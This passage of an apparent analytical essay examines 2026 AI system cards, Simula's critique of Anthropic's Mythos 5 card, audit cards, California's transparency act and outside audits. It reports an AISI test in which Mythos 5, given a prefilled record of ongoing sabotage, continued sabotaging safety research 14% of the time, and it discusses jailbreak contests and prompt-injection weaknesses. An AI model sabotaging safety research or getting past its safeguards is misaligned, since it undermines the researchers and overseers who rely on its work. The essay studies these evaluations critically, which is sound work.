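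The 2026 system cards explain more than the 2025 reports did. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic defines its two levels of cyber risk and reports attack success after one, ten and 100 attempts. It admits that its judgement about novel biological weapons is "much less clear" than for previous models. It also makes a prediction readers can check: Fable 5's cyber safeguards should survive several days of continuous attack by leading experts.

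In 2025, developers could often argue that a model wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous. That argument no longer works for the strongest models in cybersecurity. Android Central reports that Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" level for cyber risk and that OpenAI released it with its most dangerous abilities blocked. Anthropic released Fable 5 on similar reasoning. The safety of such a release depends mainly on whether the safeguards hold, so the caveats on a jailbreak contest matter much more than they did when models were less capable.

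### Simula's analysis and the developers' side

In July 2026, researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on private tests, large amounts of computing power or settings that customers can't use. The researchers also found that Anthropic had reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They found similar problems in OpenAI's documents and consider them common across the industry.

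The browser results support this criticism because the card's summary left them out. The criticism is less fair about the decline in how the model responds to users who discuss suicide and self-harm, because the summary mentions that decline and the changes Anthropic made to reduce it.

Simula's own summary also omits an important condition. It describes Mythos 5 as about seven times more likely than older models to "compromise safety research tasks". The figure comes from an AISI test in which the testers wrote the beginning of a record in which the model was already sabotaging research, then let the model continue. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview. Without that opening, Mythos 5 never sabotaged the research.

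AISI considered the higher rate noteworthy because a model in real use might also get partway into bad behaviour and continue. But a reader of Simula's summary would probably imagine a model that starts sabotaging research by itself. Critics can make scope errors as easily as companies do, by leaving out the test conditions when they report a bad result.

Developers can fairly reply that openness makes them look worse. Simula could criticise the AISI result only because Anthropic had published it, along with AISI's most critical conclusions. A company that published only praise would give critics no such material to quote. Simula credits Anthropic with providing more information than its competitors about how its models compare with rival ones and whether test questions had got into the training data. If journalists and researchers punish each disclosure, companies have a reason to disclose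 less.

That is a good argument for judging a card partly by how much it reveals, but it is a weaker defence of a launch announcement, because the same company writes both and knows which conditions the announcement omits. Developers also can't expect customers to find a caveat on page 67 of the card when the announcement gives them no reason to look for it.

Cards can also change after publication. Anthropic revised the Mythos 5 card twice in its first three weeks. One revision described a change to a safeguard against using the model to develop rival AI systems. The other corrected the misalignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low", to match the main text. Anthropic lists these changes at the front of the card, but a customer who saved the first version would have an out-of-date description of the product.

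### Audit cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to report the circumstances of an AI evaluation, either in a separate document or as part of a system card. Evaluators would say who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and whether anyone else reviewed their work. They would also state their assumptions, the limits of their findings, and the reasons for their choices.

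The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they covered each subject. A score of 0 means a report had no information on the subject, and 2 means its information was comprehensive.

| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Review by others | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
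| Selection and payment of evaluators | 0.15 |

Readers need information on the two lowest-scoring subjects to judge how thoroughly the evaluators could investigate and whether they had a reason not to. Patel and other researchers raised the same questions about laboratories that certify security products. The scores measure only how complete the reports were, not how good the evaluations were.

An audit card for Fable 5's public jailbreak contest would be easy to write, because most of the information is already in the system card. It would record that contestants attacked an older model, could not heavily automate their attacks, and earned rewards for finding jailbreaks. The rewards make the result more convincing, because they gave contestants a reason to succeed. But an audit card would not help someone who reads only the announcement, so companies would also need to state the most important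 limits beside the claim wherever they repeat it.

Staufer and colleagues also include signs that a result has expired, such as further training of the model or a change in how people use it. The retailer's website could give the version tested beside "independently red-teamed" and add that the result expires when the retailer changes the model or its tools.

### Legal duties and outside audits

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or about how they manage the risks. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and must not mislead people about whether they follow it. These bans don't apply to statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances.

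The act could deter a company from inventing a test result or concealing a serious danger, but it would do less about the omissions described above. It defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A weak score on prompt injection in a browser would seldom indicate a risk that large. A developer that sincerely overestimated what its tests showed, and gave sensible reasons at the time, could probably rely on the good-faith exception.

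Outside audits could provide a check before anything goes wrong. Staufer and colleagues found that governments' and companies' rules for AI increasingly rely on audits, but that most give little guidance on how auditors should report their findings. People could easily read too much into an audit of a developer's internal controls, meaning its procedures for tasks such as testing models, approving releases and reporting incidents. Such an audit can establish that the procedures exist and that staff follow them, which is useful because even a good procedure protects nobody if staff ignore it. But it doesn't establish that the procedures are adequate or that a particular model is safe.

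Suppose an auditor had visited Anthropic in early June and confirmed that staff had run every alignment test on the company's list for Mythos 5. The auditor could have been right, but the list did not yet include a cyber exercise with no permitted solution.
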